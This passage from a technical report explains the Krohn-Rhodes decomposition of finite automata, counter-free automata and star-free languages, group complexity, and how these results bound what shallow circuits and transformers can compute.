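# Krohn-Rhodes decomposition and counter-free automata as bounds on shallow circuits and neural networks

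## Automata, monoids and shallow circuits

A finite automaton is a mathematical model of a machine with a fixed amount of memory. It reads a string of symbols from left to right and updates its internal state after each one, choosing from a finite set of states. In 1965 Kenneth Krohn and John Rhodes proved that every finite automaton factors into a chain of simple parts, roughly as a whole number factors into primes. Each part is either a memory cell, which later inputs can only overwrite, or a counter, which comes from the algebra of groups. Complexity theorists later found that an automaton's counters largely determine how fast a parallel circuit can simulate it. Counter-free automata, which have no counters, are among the easier ones to simulate. Since about 2022 machine learning researchers have used the same results to work out what neural networks can and cannot compute.

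An automaton reads symbols one at a time, and its state after each symbol depends on its state after the previous one. A parallel device receives all the symbols at once and runs for a fixed number of steps, however long the input is. *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* (Liu, Ash and colleagues, 2022) examines when one such device, the transformer, can give the same answer as an automaton. Transformers are the type of neural network behind current language models. A transformer may take in thousands of symbols and have as few as six layers, which is too few to imitate an automaton at one step per layer.

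### From automata to monoids

A deterministic finite automaton has a finite set Q of states, a finite alphabet of input symbols, a start state, a set of accepting states, and a transition function δ that gives the next state δ(q, a) for each state q and symbol a. The automaton accepts a word (a finite string of symbols) if reading the word from the start state ends in an accepting state. The words it accepts make up its language, and a language is regular if some finite automaton accepts exactly the words in it.

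Each input symbol a defines a map from the state set Q to itself, sending each state q to δ(q, a). A word defines the map that applies its symbols' maps one after another in reading order. The transition monoid of the automaton is the set of all maps defined by words, with composition as its operation. A monoid is a set with an associative operation and an identity element, which here is the map defined by the empty word. There are only |Q|^|Q| maps from Q to itself, so the transition monoid is finite, although it can be far larger than the automaton. In the products below, xy means x first, then y.

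The flip-flop is a memory cell with two states, a and b, and three inputs, "keep", "set to a" and "set to b". Its transition monoid has three elements. Tesson and Thérien write them as 1, s and r in *Logic Meets Algebra*, with xs = s and xr = r for every x. The last write therefore determines the state, and no later input can recover what a write has erased.

Parity is the language of strings of zeros and ones with an even number of ones. An automaton can recognize it with two states, "even" and "odd". Reading a 0 leaves the state unchanged, and reading a 1 swaps the two states. The transition monoid therefore contains only the identity and the swap. The swap is its own inverse, so every element has an inverse and the monoid is a group, the cyclic group of order two, written C2.

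The language (aa)* consists of the words of even length over the single letter a. Its automaton also has two states, which every symbol swaps, and its transition monoid is again C2, so a criterion based only on the monoid cannot distinguish (aa)* from parity. But if the designer of a parallel device knows the input length n, the answer for (aa)* is fixed before the device reads anything, whereas changing any one symbol changes the answer for parity. The languages differ in which monoid elements the words of a given length can reach. For example, one letter of (aa)* always gives the swap, while one symbol of a parity input may give the swap or the identity.

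S5 is the group of all 120 permutations of five objects. Following a shell game with five cups is a computation in S5, where the inputs are shuffles and the task is to say where each cup ended up. The order of the shuffles matters. Swapping the objects in places 1 and 2, then those in places 2 and 3, moves the object that started in place 1 to place 3, while making the same swaps in the opposite order moves it to place 2. The word problem of a monoid is the task of computing the product of a given sequence of its elements, which formalizes what the machine-learning literature calls state tracking. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) uses a yes-or-no version that asks whether the product is the identity. For a fixed group, this version is enough to find the product, because one can test whether the product equals g by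 appending the inverse of g and asking the yes-or-no question. For S5, this takes 120 tests, which can run in parallel.

Many automata can recognize the same language, so an automaton's transition monoid may contain structure that the language does not need. The syntactic monoid of a regular language avoids this because it is the transition monoid of the smallest deterministic automaton for the language. It can also be defined without an automaton. Two words u and v represent the same element if, for all words x and y, xuy and xvy are either both in the language or both outside it. Tesson and Thérien compute the syntactic monoid of (ab)*, the language consisting of the empty word, ab, abab and so on. A word containing aa or bb cannot be extended to a word in this language, so all such words represent a single element, 0. The monoid has six elements: 1, a, b, ab, ba and 0.

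Division formalizes the idea that one monoid can simulate another. A monoid M divides a monoid N if M is a homomorphic image of a submonoid of N. A submonoid is a subset that contains the identity and is closed under the operation, and a homomorphism is a map that preserves products and the identity. For example, an automaton that counts ones modulo 4 has as its transition monoid C4, the cyclic group of order four. Reducing the count modulo 2 is a homomorphism from C4 onto C2, so C2 divides C4. Correspondingly, the modulo-4 automaton recognizes parity if its accepting states are the counts 0 and 2.

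Division also gives impossibility results. The syntactic monoid of a language divides the transition monoid of every automaton that recognizes the language. *An Algebraic View of the Expressivity of Recurrent Language Models* (Nowak, Cotterell and Boumasmoud, 2026) bases its whole treatment of recurrent networks on this standard fact. Every element of the flip-flop monoid satisfies xx = x, and homomorphisms preserve this equation. The swap in C2 violates it, since two swaps give the identity. Therefore C2 does not divide the flip-flop monoid, and no automaton whose transition monoid is the flip-flop monoid can recognize parity, whatever its accepting states.

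### Four classes of circuits

The Boolean circuit is the usual model of a parallel device with few steps. Gates compute simple functions of true-or-false values, wires carry the results to later gates, and there are no loops. A circuit's size is its number of gates, which corresponds to the amount of hardware. Its depth is the length of the longest path from an input to the output, which corresponds to parallel running time. A circuit handles inputs of only one length, so recognizing a language takes a family of circuits, one for each input length n.

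| Class | Gates | Depth | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| AC0 | AND, OR and NOT, with any number of inputs to AND and OR | constant | polynomial in n |
| ACC0 | the same, plus gates that count modulo a fixed number m | constant | polynomial in n |
| TC0 | AND, OR and NOT, plus threshold gates | constant | polynomial in n |
| NC1 | AND and OR with two inputs, and NOT | O(log n) | polynomial in n |

A threshold gate outputs 1 if at least a fixed number k of its inputs are 1. The majority gate is the case where k is just over half the number of inputs. Definitions of the modular gate differ. Tesson and Thérien let it output 1 when the number of ones among its inputs is divisible by m, while Barrington and Maciel (2000), in *Boolean Formulas, NC1, and M-Programs*, let it output 1 when that number is not divisible by m. A NOT gate converts one into the other, so both definitions give the same class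 ACC0. Barrington and Maciel also point out that the size condition on NC1 is redundant, because a circuit of depth d with two-input gates expands into a tree with at most 2^d leaves, which is n^c when d = c·log₂ n.

A constant-depth circuit can simulate the flip-flop. Suppose the cell starts in state a and the circuit has to decide whether it ends in state b. For each position i, one AND gate checks that symbol i is "set to b" and that every later symbol is "keep". A single OR gate combines the n results. The circuit has two layers of gates at every input length, so the flip-flop is in AC0.

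The classes form the chain AC0 ⊆ ACC0 ⊆ TC0 ⊆ NC1. The first inclusion holds by definition, and it is strict because parity lies outside AC0. The second holds because threshold gates can simulate a modular gate. They can test whether exactly k inputs are 1 by checking that at least k are but not at least k + 1, and an OR of these tests over all multiples k of m gives the mod-m gate. The third holds because circuits of logarithmic depth can count the 1s in their input. Whether ACC0 and TC0 are strictly smaller than NC1 is a long-standing open problem, and Göller and Manuel still treat a separation as hypothetical in *A Circuit Complexity Trichotomy For Regular Languages* (November 2026). They note that if either class differs from NC1, some regular language lies outside that class. The word problem of S5 is one such language, since it is as hard as any problem in NC1.

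If the circuits for different input lengths can be unrelated, a family can recognize even undecidable languages. One example is the set of strings of n ones for which the n-th Turing machine halts, because the circuit for each length n can have the right answer built in. A uniformity condition rules this out by requiring that a single algorithm with very limited resources, such as logarithmic memory, construct the circuit for every n.

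The running examples differ mainly in circuit depth and hardly in size. Göller and Manuel count the AND and OR gates a regular language needs when gates can have any number of inputs and circuits can have any depth. They prove that this number is either constant, between log n and log n · log log n, or proportional to n, up to constant factors. *Rational Reductions and Regular Languages of Constant Circuit Complexity* (Göller and Manuel, 2026) had already shown that (aa)*, like every regular language over a single letter, needs only a constant number of gates. The other three examples each have a neutral symbol, one whose insertion never changes the answer: "keep" for the flip-flop, 0 for parity and the identity permutation for S5. For such languages, fewer than linearly many gates suffice only if the syntactic monoid contains no nontrivial group and all its idempotents (elements with xx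 = x) commute with every element. Parity and S5 fail the first condition. The flip-flop fails the second, since "set to a" followed by "set to b" differs from the reverse order. All three therefore need linearly many gates, although the flip-flop has circuits of depth two and S5 probably has no constant-depth circuits of polynomial size, even with threshold gates.

### Why every regular language is in NC1

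Logarithmic depth is always enough because composition of maps is associative. To find the map of a whole word, one can compose the first symbol's map with the second's, the third's with the fourth's and so on, all at the same time, then compose the results in pairs, and continue until a single map remains. Applying this map to the start state gives the final state.

For parity on the input 10110101, let k be the identity map, which keeps the state, and let t be the swap. These maps compose as kk = k, kt = tk = t and tt = k.

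| Stage | Contents |
|---|---|
| Input symbols | 1 0 1 1 0 1 0 1 |
| Each symbol as a map | t k t t k t k t |
| After round 1 | t k t t |
| After round 2 | t k |
| After round 3 | t |

The final map t sends "even" to "odd", which is correct because the input contains five ones. Seven compositions in three rounds replace eight sequential steps. An input of a million symbols takes 20 rounds.

A node in the middle of this tree stores a map from states to states rather than a single state, because the automaton's state at that point depends on symbols further to the left. The description of the map does not grow with the length of the word, because the transition monoid is finite. For S5, each node stores one of 120 permutations, which fits into seven bits. Composing two maps is thus a function from a fixed number of bits to a fixed number of bits, which a circuit of fixed size and depth with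 two-input gates can compute. With ⌈log₂ n⌉ rounds, the total depth is O(log n), so the language is in NC1.

In 1980, Ladner and Fischer's *Parallel Prefix Computation* gave a refined version that produces the state after every symbol, not just the last. It needs ⌈log₂ n⌉ rounds of compositions and fewer than 4n compositions in total. Their main application was adding two binary numbers, where the carry is the sequential part. At each digit position, two 0s set the carry to 0, two 1s set it to 1, and unequal bits leave it unchanged. The carry therefore behaves as a flip-flop, and the resulting adders have depth 2⌈log₂ n⌉ + 2. Liu and colleagues built the same tree inside a transformer to prove that transformers with O(log n) layers and modest width can simulate every finite automaton.

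A circuit could reach constant depth by looking up the answer for the whole input in a table, but the table would need an entry for each of the exponentially many inputs. Merging log₂ n maps in each round instead of two keeps the tables polynomial in size, because a table for that many elements of a monoid M has |M|^(log₂ n) = n^(log₂ |M|) entries. The number of rounds falls to about log n / log log n, which still grows with n. Reaching constant depth with polynomial size requires some special property of the monoid. The flip-flop circuit, for example, used the fact that only the last write counts. For other automata, the approach is to split them into a cascade of simpler ones.

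### Transformers as constant-depth circuits

A transformer has a fixed number of layers. In each layer, every position first computes a weighted average of the numbers stored at the input positions (the attention step), and a small feed-forward network then processes each position separately. A circuit of constant depth and polynomial size can carry out either step, so the whole transformer can be written as a circuit of this kind. Its class depends on the precision, meaning the number of bits the transformer uses to store each number. Suppose a layer has to find out how many of n symbols are ones. Changing one symbol changes the average by only 1/n, so the stored numbers need about log₂ n bits to register the change. With that many bits, averaging can simulate a threshold gate and the transformer falls within TC0. With a constant number of bits, the transformer cannot count accurately on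 long inputs, and Li and colleagues proved that it then falls within AC0. Svete, Merrill and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Padded Transformer Expressivity*, showed that both bounds are exact for transformers that receive enough blank symbols after the input as working space; for ordinary transformers they are upper bounds. Even polynomially many bits keep the transformer within TC0, according to *Transformers in Uniform TC⁰* (2024). Real hardware uses a constant number of bits, but the logarithmic model is more faithful on inputs of practical length. *A Logic for Expressing Log-Precision Transformers* (2022) estimates that the common 16-bit format float16 can average up to about 10⁸ tokens evenly, which is more than a typical context window holds.

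## The Krohn-Rhodes decomposition

### Cascades and wreath products

The automaton that counts ones modulo 4 has four states, but two automata with two states each can do the same computation by storing the count in binary. The low bit flips at every 1 in the input. The high bit flips at a 1 only if the low bit was already 1, because only then is there a carry. The high-bit automaton therefore has to read the state of the low-bit automaton, but not vice versa. DeDeo (2011), in *Effective Theories for Circuits and Automata*, uses this pair as a first example of a cascade, a sequence of automata in which each one reads only the input symbol and the current states of the earlier automata.

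Zimmermann (2020), in *On Krohn-Rhodes Theory for Semiautomata*, defines the cascade of two automata A and B through a connection mapping ω, which turns a state s of A and an input symbol a into an input symbol ω(s, a) for B. On reading a, the cascade moves from the pair of states (s, r) to

(s·a, r·ω(s, a)),

where s·a is the state that A reaches from s on reading a. B reacts to the state that A was in before the update. In the modulo-4 counter, ω(0, 1) is "keep" and ω(1, 1) is "flip". If ω ignores s and simply passes a on, the two automata run side by side without any connection.

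Some automata can be split this way by grouping their states consistently into blocks, so that every input symbol sends all the states of a block into a single block. In the modulo-4 counter, the even counts and the odd counts form two such blocks. From a consistent grouping, Zimmermann builds a cascade in which the first automaton tracks the current block and the second tracks the position within it. The second automaton needs only as many states as the largest block. One of his examples has seven states in blocks {1, 2, 3}, {4, 5, 6} and {7}, so two three-state automata can simulate it.

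The wreath product is the algebraic counterpart of the cascade. Suppose the earlier machine has state set Y and a monoid N of maps on Y, and the later machine has state set X and a monoid M of maps on X. An element of the wreath product is a pair (n, f), where n is an element of N and f is a function that assigns an element f(y) of M to each state y. The pair acts on the combined states by

(y, x)·(n, f) = (y·n, x·f(y)).

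Doing (n, f) first and (k, g) second gives the multiplication formula

(n, f)(k, g) = (nk, h), where h(y) = f(y) g(y·n).

The function g takes y·n rather than y because the earlier machine has already moved by the second step. The formula comes from *The Krohn-Rhodes Theorem and Local Divisors* (Diekert, Kufleitner and Steinberg, 2011), which, like many papers, writes the components in the opposite order.

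We can check the formula on the modulo-4 counter. Both machines have the monoid C2, and reading a 1 corresponds to the pair (flip, f), where f(0) = keep and f(1) = flip. Squaring this pair gives flip·flip = keep in the earlier component and a function h in the later one, with h(0) = f(0)f(1) = flip and h(1) = f(1)f(0) = flip. Two ones therefore restore the low bit and flip the high bit, whatever the count was, and four ones change nothing. The pair generates a copy of C4 inside the wreath product of C2 with C2. A wreath product has |N|·|M|^|Y| elements, which here is 2·2² = 8. The wreath product is associative up to renaming, so chains of three or more machines need no brackets.

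### The theorem

Krohn and Rhodes first proved their theorem in a joint doctoral thesis and published it in *Algebraic Theory of Machines. I* (1965). Its statement for monoids is this:

*Every finite monoid M divides an iterated wreath product of flip-flop monoids and nontrivial simple groups, and each of these simple groups divides M.*

A simple group is one whose only homomorphic images are itself and the trivial group. The cyclic groups of prime order are simple, and the smallest noncommutative simple group is A5, the group of the 60 even permutations of five objects. For automata, the theorem means that a cascade of flip-flops and simple-group counters can simulate any finite automaton. A decoding map turns each combined state of the cascade into a state of the original automaton. If M contains no nontrivial group, flip-flops alone are enough.

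DeDeo points out an asymmetry between the two kinds of parts. There are infinitely many simple groups, and none of them can replace another, whereas all irreversible behaviour can be built from the same two-state memory cell.

### A machine with toggles and resets

The smallest machine that needs both kinds of parts has two states, 0 and 1, and three inputs. T toggles the state, R0 resets it to 0 and R1 resets it to 1. Grouping states cannot help decompose this machine, because a block can only contain one state or both.

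The cascade has two components. The first tracks the parity p of all toggles so far and ignores resets. The second is a flip-flop with state f that ignores toggles and, on a reset to r, stores r XOR p (1 if the two bits differ, 0 if they agree). The decoded state is f XOR p.

This works because f = r XOR p₀, where r is the last reset value and p₀ is the parity at the time of that reset. Then f XOR p = r XOR (p₀ XOR p), and p₀ XOR p is the parity of the toggles since the reset. Before the first reset, f holds the start state. The table follows the input T R1 T T R0 T from state 0, with p = 0 and f = 0 at the start.

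| Input | p | Instruction to the flip-flop | f | Decoded state f XOR p | State of the original machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| T | 1 | keep | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| R1 | 1 | set to 1 XOR 1 = 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| T | 0 | keep | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| T | 1 | keep | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| R0 | 1 | set to 0 XOR 1 = 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| T | 0 | keep | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Both machines give 1, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1.

The same trick works for any group of permutations with resets added. Diekert and colleagues let the earlier component keep the product g of all permutations so far, and the later component store a state x. The decoded state is x·g. On a reset to z, the later component stores z·g⁻¹, so that applying g gives z.

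The counter has to come first in this example. Suppose an aperiodic machine (one whose monoid contains no nontrivial group) came first and a group component second. Each input to the group component permutes its states without merging any. If the aperiodic machine starts in a fixed state and the group component can start in any state, then after the cascade reads R0, the group component can still be in any state, but every combined state must decode to 0. The aperiodic machine's state alone therefore determines the answer after a reset, and must still determine it after any number of toggles. But when an aperiodic machine reads the same symbol repeatedly, its state eventually stops changing, so it cannot track whether the number of toggles is even or odd.

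### Why division replaces embedding

Every finite group embeds in a wreath product of its simple factors, but a monoid M generally does not embed in the wreath product of its decomposition. Diekert and colleagues point out that the monoid of all maps from a set X to itself embeds in a wreath product only if it already embeds in one of the factors.

The toggle-and-reset machine shows why. Its monoid consists of all four maps on two states: the identity, the swap t, and the resets r0 and r1. The wreath product of C2 with the flip-flop monoid has 2·3² = 18 elements. Suppose it contained a copy of these four. Since r0·r0 = r0, and only the identity in C2 satisfies xx = x, the C2 component of r0 would be the identity. A toggle just before a reset has no effect, so t·r0 = r0, and the C2 component of t would also be the identity. But every element whose C2 component is the identity satisfies xx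 = x, because every element of the flip-flop monoid does. The swap does not satisfy xx = x, so the wreath product contains no copy of the machine's monoid.

Division allows several elements of the cascade to represent one element of the original. In the wreath product, the elements for T, R0 and R1 generate a submonoid of six elements: the identity, the toggle, and two versions of each reset, one that flips the parity and one that preserves it. Ignoring this difference gives a homomorphism from these six elements onto the four elements of the original monoid. Likewise, the cascade has four combined states (p, f), two for each state of the original machine.

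### In what sense the factors are prime

A prime number that divides a product of two integers divides at least one of them. Krohn and Rhodes extended this property to monoids, calling a monoid prime if, whenever it divides a wreath product of two monoids, it divides at least one of them. They proved that the prime monoids are exactly the finite simple groups and the submonoids of the flip-flop monoid.

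M therefore determines which simple groups any decomposition needs. If a simple group G divides M, then G divides the wreath product and, being prime, divides one of its components. No flip-flop has a nontrivial group among its divisors, so that component is a group. For example, any cascade for a machine that can simulate the 120 permutations in S5 needs a group component that A5 divides. This half of the theory gives impossibility results, in addition to the constructions that the decomposition provides.

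Unlike the prime factors of an integer, the factors do not determine the monoid, because the wiring matters too. The modulo-4 counter and a pair of unconnected parity counters both consist of two copies of C2, but in the unconnected pair every element is its own inverse, which is false in C4. The number of times a factor occurs can also differ between decompositions of M. For finite groups, the Jordan–Hölder theorem guarantees that every way of breaking a group down gives the same simple factors with the same multiplicities. No such guarantee holds for monoids. For example, one decomposition of the monoid of all maps on three states uses C2 twice and C3 once. An older inductive proof, in Samuel Eilenberg's 1976 textbook, splits off the permutations of the three states and then needs three copies of the monoid of all maps on two states, so it uses C2 four times.

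### A proof by local divisors

The theorem has several proofs. The one by Diekert and colleagues is among the shortest, and it gives the cascade explicitly. It works by cutting the input at every occurrence of one irreversible symbol.

Let M act on a state set X, and add to M any missing resets, so that it has one for each state. Choose a set of generators for M that is as small as possible. If all the generators are permutations, M is a group and this part of the proof is done. Otherwise, pick a generator c that is not a permutation, and let N be the submonoid that the other generators produce. Then N is smaller than M, because c cannot be a product of the other generators.

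Now build a cascade of two machines. The earlier one, the segment machine, keeps the product n of all the symbols since the last c. The later one, the checkpoint machine, keeps the state p that the automaton was in right after the last c. The current state is then p·n. The updates are as follows:

- On a generator a other than c, the segment machine replaces n by na, and the checkpoint machine does nothing.
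- On c, the checkpoint machine moves from p to p·nc, and the segment machine resets to the empty product.
- Before the first c there is no checkpoint, so the segment machine keeps the automaton's actual state y. When the first c comes, the checkpoint machine resets to y·c.
- On a reset to a state z, the segment machine resets to z and treats it as an actual state.

For the input abcba from state q, the segment machine holds q·ab when c arrives. The checkpoint machine then stores q·abc and keeps it while the segment machine computes the product ba. Decoding gives (q·abc)·ba, the correct state.

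The segment machine uses only N and resets, so it is simpler than the original. The checkpoint machine uses the local divisor M_c, a monoid that contains the moves from p to p·nc and is smaller than M. Its elements are c and all products cmc with m in M. Its multiplication ∘ merges the c at the end of one element with the c at the start of the next, so that mc ∘ cn = mcn, and its identity is c. The move from p to p·nc is the action of the element cnc. Since c has no inverse, M_c does not contain the identity of M and therefore has fewer elements than M. M_c also divides M, and so does every group inside it, so the proof introduces only groups that already divide M.

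Applying the same step to both machines, and repeating it, must end, because the monoids keep shrinking. What remains is a chain of groups with resets. Three further steps turn these into the parts that the theorem allows:

1. The correction trick from the toggle-and-reset machine separates each group from its resets. The resets become a memory with several values that can only keep its value or take a new one.
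2. A memory with k values becomes k − 1 flip-flops. Diekert and colleagues split off one value at a time. A binary code would need only ⌈log₂ k⌉ flip-flops.
3. If a group G is not simple, it has a proper nontrivial normal subgroup H, whose cosets (the shifted copies of H that fill out G) form a smaller group G/H. The earlier component keeps track of the coset and the later one of the position inside it. In the modulo-4 counter, the coset is the low bit and the position is the high bit. Because |H|·|G/H| = |G|, this step adds no states.

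### How long the cascade can get

The proof by local divisors bounds the number of components by |M|(|M| + |X|)·2^|M|. This is exponential in the size of the monoid, which can be as large as |X|^|X|. The older holonomy decomposition, introduced by Paul Zeiger in 1967 and given its definitive form by Eilenberg, has a better bound. Diekert and colleagues note that its length is at most exponential in the number of states |X|, though the proof is more technical than theirs. It tracks the sets of states that the automaton can still be in after reading a word from an unknown start state, and each level of the cascade narrows such a set to a smaller one, without using induction.

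Holonomy goes beyond grouping states into blocks because the sets at one level may overlap. DeDeo used an implementation in the computer algebra system GAP to decompose an eight-state automaton with two input letters into a three-level cascade. The top level has three sets of states, and it counts modulo 3 on one letter and resets on the other. The two lower levels consist of C2 counters with resets. Two of the eight states belong to all three top-level sets, so the top level does not assign each state to a single block, as a consistent grouping would.

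Actual decompositions can be far shorter than the bounds. One example is the monoid of all maps on n states, the largest that an n-state automaton can have. It can be generated by a swap of two states, a cycle through all n states, and a map c that merges state n into state n − 1 and fixes the rest. The swap and the cycle generate the symmetric group Sₙ of all permutations, and the local divisor at c is a copy of the monoid of all maps on n − 1 states. Repeating the local divisor step gives a chain with Sₙ first, then Sₙ₋₁ and so on down to S₂, each with resets. Holonomy gives the same n − 1 groups in the same order, but with smaller state sets. The level with Sₖ has k states under holonomy and k + k! under local divisors, or 5 and 125 states for k = 5.

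For n = 5, the holonomy chain breaks down further into 19 components: nine simple groups (A5 once, C3 twice and C2 six times) and ten flip-flops. The monoid has 5⁵ = 3125 elements, and the general bound from local divisors on the number of components has more than 900 digits. The cascade depends only on the automaton, not on the input, so if each component has a constant-depth circuit, or takes a fixed number of layers in a neural network, the whole cascade has constant depth too.

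### Group complexity

Since the number of components varies from one decomposition to the next, Krohn and Rhodes looked for a number that depends on the monoid alone. The group complexity of M, also called Krohn–Rhodes complexity, is the smallest n for which M divides a wreath product of the form

A₀ ≀ G₁ ≀ A₁ ≀ … ≀ Gₙ ≀ Aₙ,

where every Gᵢ is a group and every Aᵢ is an aperiodic monoid. It is the least number of group layers, with any amount of irreversible memory between them. Here the groups need not be simple. A wreath product of groups is again a group, so neighbouring group components merge into one layer.

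Aperiodic monoids have complexity 0. Every nontrivial group has complexity 1, and so does the toggle-and-reset machine. Margolis, Rhodes and Schilling (2024) recall in *Decidability of Krohn–Rhodes complexity for all finite semigroups and automata* that the monoid of all maps on k states has complexity k − 1, so complexity has no upper bound. The chain of symmetric groups in the previous example therefore has the fewest possible group layers.

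Any explicit decomposition gives an upper bound on the complexity. Another simple upper bound is the number of levels at which the monoid contains nontrivial groups. In the monoid of all maps on k states, the maps whose image has j states contain copies of Sⱼ, which is nontrivial for j = 2, …, k. The bound is therefore k − 1, which equals the complexity. The monoid of partial one-to-one maps on k points also has k − 1 such levels, but its complexity is only 1 for every k above 1. In 1980, Stuart Margolis proved another upper bound, the largest number of states that any single map sends to the same state.

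Finding the exact complexity can be hard even when the upper bound is 2. In *The Margolis-Rhodes Monoid of Continuous Functions on a Graph*, Margolis and Rhodes (2026) study partial maps on the vertices of a graph under which the preimage of any vertex or edge is a vertex, an edge or empty. These maps send at most two vertices to the same vertex, so the complexity of the monoid they form is at most 2. For a cycle of n vertices, the complexity is 2 exactly when n is at least 4. For a path, Margolis and Rhodes prove that it is 2 when there are at least 14 vertices.

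Whether an algorithm can compute group complexity in general was an open problem for more than 50 years. The definition ranges over infinitely many possible wreath products, so a search can find better upper bounds but cannot show that any of them is the lowest. By the end of the 1960s the problem had been solved for two classical families of semigroups (a semigroup is like a monoid but need not have an identity element). In 2012 Henckell, Rhodes and Steinberg published a computable lower bound for all finite semigroups. *Decidability of Krohn-Rhodes Complexity 1 for Finite Semigroups and Automata* (Margolis, Rhodes and Schilling, 2021) gave an algorithm that decides whether the complexity is 1. In June 2024 Margolis and colleagues announced a proof that complexity is computable for all finite semigroups. They improved the 2012 lower bound and proved that the new bound always equals the complexity.

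The proof first reduces the problem to one kind of semigroup. Every finite semigroup has a quotient S of the same complexity that acts on pairs (g, b), where g comes from a group G and b from a finite set B. Forgetting g leaves a smaller semigroup that acts on B alone, and the complexity of S is either equal to that of the smaller semigroup or one higher. An older result, the Presentation Lemma, gives a condition that distinguishes the two cases. If the smaller semigroup has complexity at most k, with k at least 1, then S has complexity at most k exactly when there is a semigroup T of complexity at most k − 1 such that S divides a machine that runs the smaller semigroup side by side with a cascade of T, the group of all permutations of B, and G.

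Every part of this condition is easy to compute except T. Without a limit on the size of T, a search for it might never end. For k = 1, T has to be aperiodic, and Margolis and colleagues proved that if a suitable T exists, one exists whose size is bounded by a computable function of the size of S, so the search is finite. For larger k, the 2024 paper uses induction. It constructs a T whose complexity is one lower than that of S, then applies the complexity-1 result to what remains.

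The result has not yet gone through the usual confirmation. The survey *Pseudovarieties of semigroups* (2025) called it an announced solution that would be a remarkable achievement "once confirmed". *Complexity of Finite Semigroups* (Margolis, Rhodes and Schilling, 2025), a peer-reviewed outline of the proof, appeared in *Semigroup Forum* in October 2025. Its abstract describes the two papers containing the full proof as recently submitted, and Margolis and Rhodes still cited both only as preprints in September 2026. They treat the question as settled and have begun to simplify the answer. Their *Aperiodic Flows on Finite Semigroups II* (2026) reduces the test for complexity 1 to monoids with a very restricted structure, which they call smallish. The results about circuits and neural networks in this report do not depend on the proof, because they use the decomposition itself and not the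 least number of group layers.

Group complexity counts layers, but it does not measure circuit depth. S5 and C2 both have complexity 1 because they are groups, but the word problem of C2 is in ACC0 and that of S5 is probably not even in TC0. The monoid of all maps on five states has complexity 4, yet its word problem is no harder than that of S5, which is already among the hardest in NC1. Mark Kambites proved in 2007 that the monoid of upper-triangular matrices of size n + 1 over a finite field has complexity n. Its word problem is nevertheless in ACC0 for every n, because all its groups are solvable, meaning that they can be broken down into commutative factors. The circuit class depends on which simple groups occur in the cascade, whereas group complexity is 1 for both C2 and A5.

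## Counter-free automata and the star-free languages

An automaton decomposes into flip-flops alone exactly when its transition monoid contains no nontrivial groups. These automata accept exactly the star-free languages, which can also be defined using regular expressions or first-order logic. The logical definition is useful for parallel computation because a first-order formula translates directly into a constant-depth circuit. Some idealized transformers also recognize exactly the star-free languages.

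### Counters

In a cascade, a counter is a component built from a group. In a single automaton, a counter is a word u that, read repeatedly, moves the automaton round a cycle of two or more distinct states. Write q·u for the state that the automaton reaches from q on reading u. Then u is a counter if some state q and some n > 1 satisfy

q·uⁿ = q but q·u ≠ q.

An automaton is counter-free if q·uⁿ = q implies q·u = q for every state q, word u and integer n ≥ 1 (*On Varieties of Ordered Automata*, 2017).

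The two-state automata for parity and (aa)* both have counters, the letters 1 and a, because each of these letters swaps the two states. The smallest automaton for (ab)* has three states:

| State | On a | On b |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (start, accepting) | 2 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 (dead end) | 0 | 0 |

The automaton is counter-free. It can go from state 1 to state 2 and back, but this takes two different letters, and reading the word ab once returns it to state 1. No other word is a counter either. A word that contains aa or bb sends every state to 0. An alternating word of odd length, such as aba, may move the automaton between states 1 and 2, but reading it again puts two equal letters next to each other and leads to 0. An alternating word of even length either returns the automaton to the state it started from or leads to 0.

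Counter-free automata can still count up to a fixed threshold. An automaton that accepts words with at least three a's moves through states 0, 1, 2 and 3 and then stays in 3. It never returns to a state it has left, so it has no counter.

An automaton is counter-free exactly when its transition monoid is aperiodic, meaning that every element x satisfies xᵏ = xᵏ⁺¹ for some k. Let x be the map induced by the word u. If u is a counter, reading it repeatedly moves some state round a cycle of more than one state, so xᵏ and xᵏ⁺¹ differ for every k. Conversely, suppose that no k satisfies xᵏ = xᵏ⁺¹. The monoid is finite, so the powers of x eventually repeat with some smallest period p > 1, and xᵏ⁺ᵖ = xᵏ for large k. Fix such a k. Since xᵏ ≠ xᵏ⁺¹, the two maps send some state r to different states. Let q = r·xᵏ. Then q·uᵖ = q but q·u ≠ q, so u is a counter. In the monoid of (ab)*, for example, aa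 = aaa = 0 and abab = ab, and every element satisfies x² = x³.

An automaton can have counters even when a smaller automaton for the same language has none. Straubing and Weil (2010), in *An Introduction to Finite Automata and their Connection to Logic*, give a four-state automaton for (ab)* in which states 3 and 4 replace the single dead state, and every letter swaps them. The automaton still accepts exactly (ab)*, because both states reject and neither leads back to states 1 and 2. But each letter is now a counter, and the maps of aa and aaa form a copy of C2 inside the transition monoid. Merging states 3 and 4 gives back the three-state automaton and removes the group.

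One should therefore apply the test to the minimal automaton. If some automaton for a language is counter-free, the minimal one is too, because division preserves the equation xᵏ = xᵏ⁺¹.

### Expressions, formulas and the equivalence theorem

Ordinary regular expressions use union, concatenation and the Kleene star, which allows any number of repetitions. A star-free expression may use complement instead of the star, and can still describe some infinite languages. Over the alphabet A = {a, b}, the complement of the empty language is A*, the set of all words. The expression A*aA* describes the words with at least one a, and its complement is b*.

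The usual expression for (ab)* contains a star, but the language is star-free. A nonempty word belongs to it exactly when the word starts with a, ends with b and contains neither aa nor bb. Straubing and Weil turn this description into the expression

(ab)* = {ε} ∪ (aA* ∩ A*b ∩ ¬(A*(aa ∪ bb)A*)),

where ε is the empty word and ¬ stands for complement. Union and complement together give intersection, so the expression uses no further operations.

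The same description works as a formula of first-order logic with order, written FO[<]. Its variables stand for positions in the word, x < y means that x comes before y, and a(x) means that position x carries the letter a. Three abbreviations help:

- first(x) stands for ¬∃y (y < x).
- last(x) stands for ¬∃y (x < y).
- next(x, y) stands for x < y ∧ ¬∃z (x < z ∧ z < y).

A sentence for (ab)* is then

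∀x (first(x) → a(x)) ∧ ∀x (last(x) → b(x)) ∧ ¬∃x ∃y (next(x, y) ∧ ((a(x) ∧ a(y)) ∨ (b(x) ∧ b(y)))).

The empty word satisfies it because it has no positions.

Linear temporal logic, or LTL, has no variables. Each formula describes the word from the point of view of one position, and operators such as "next" (X), "always from here on" (G) and "until" (U) refer to other positions. At the first position of a nonempty word, the formula

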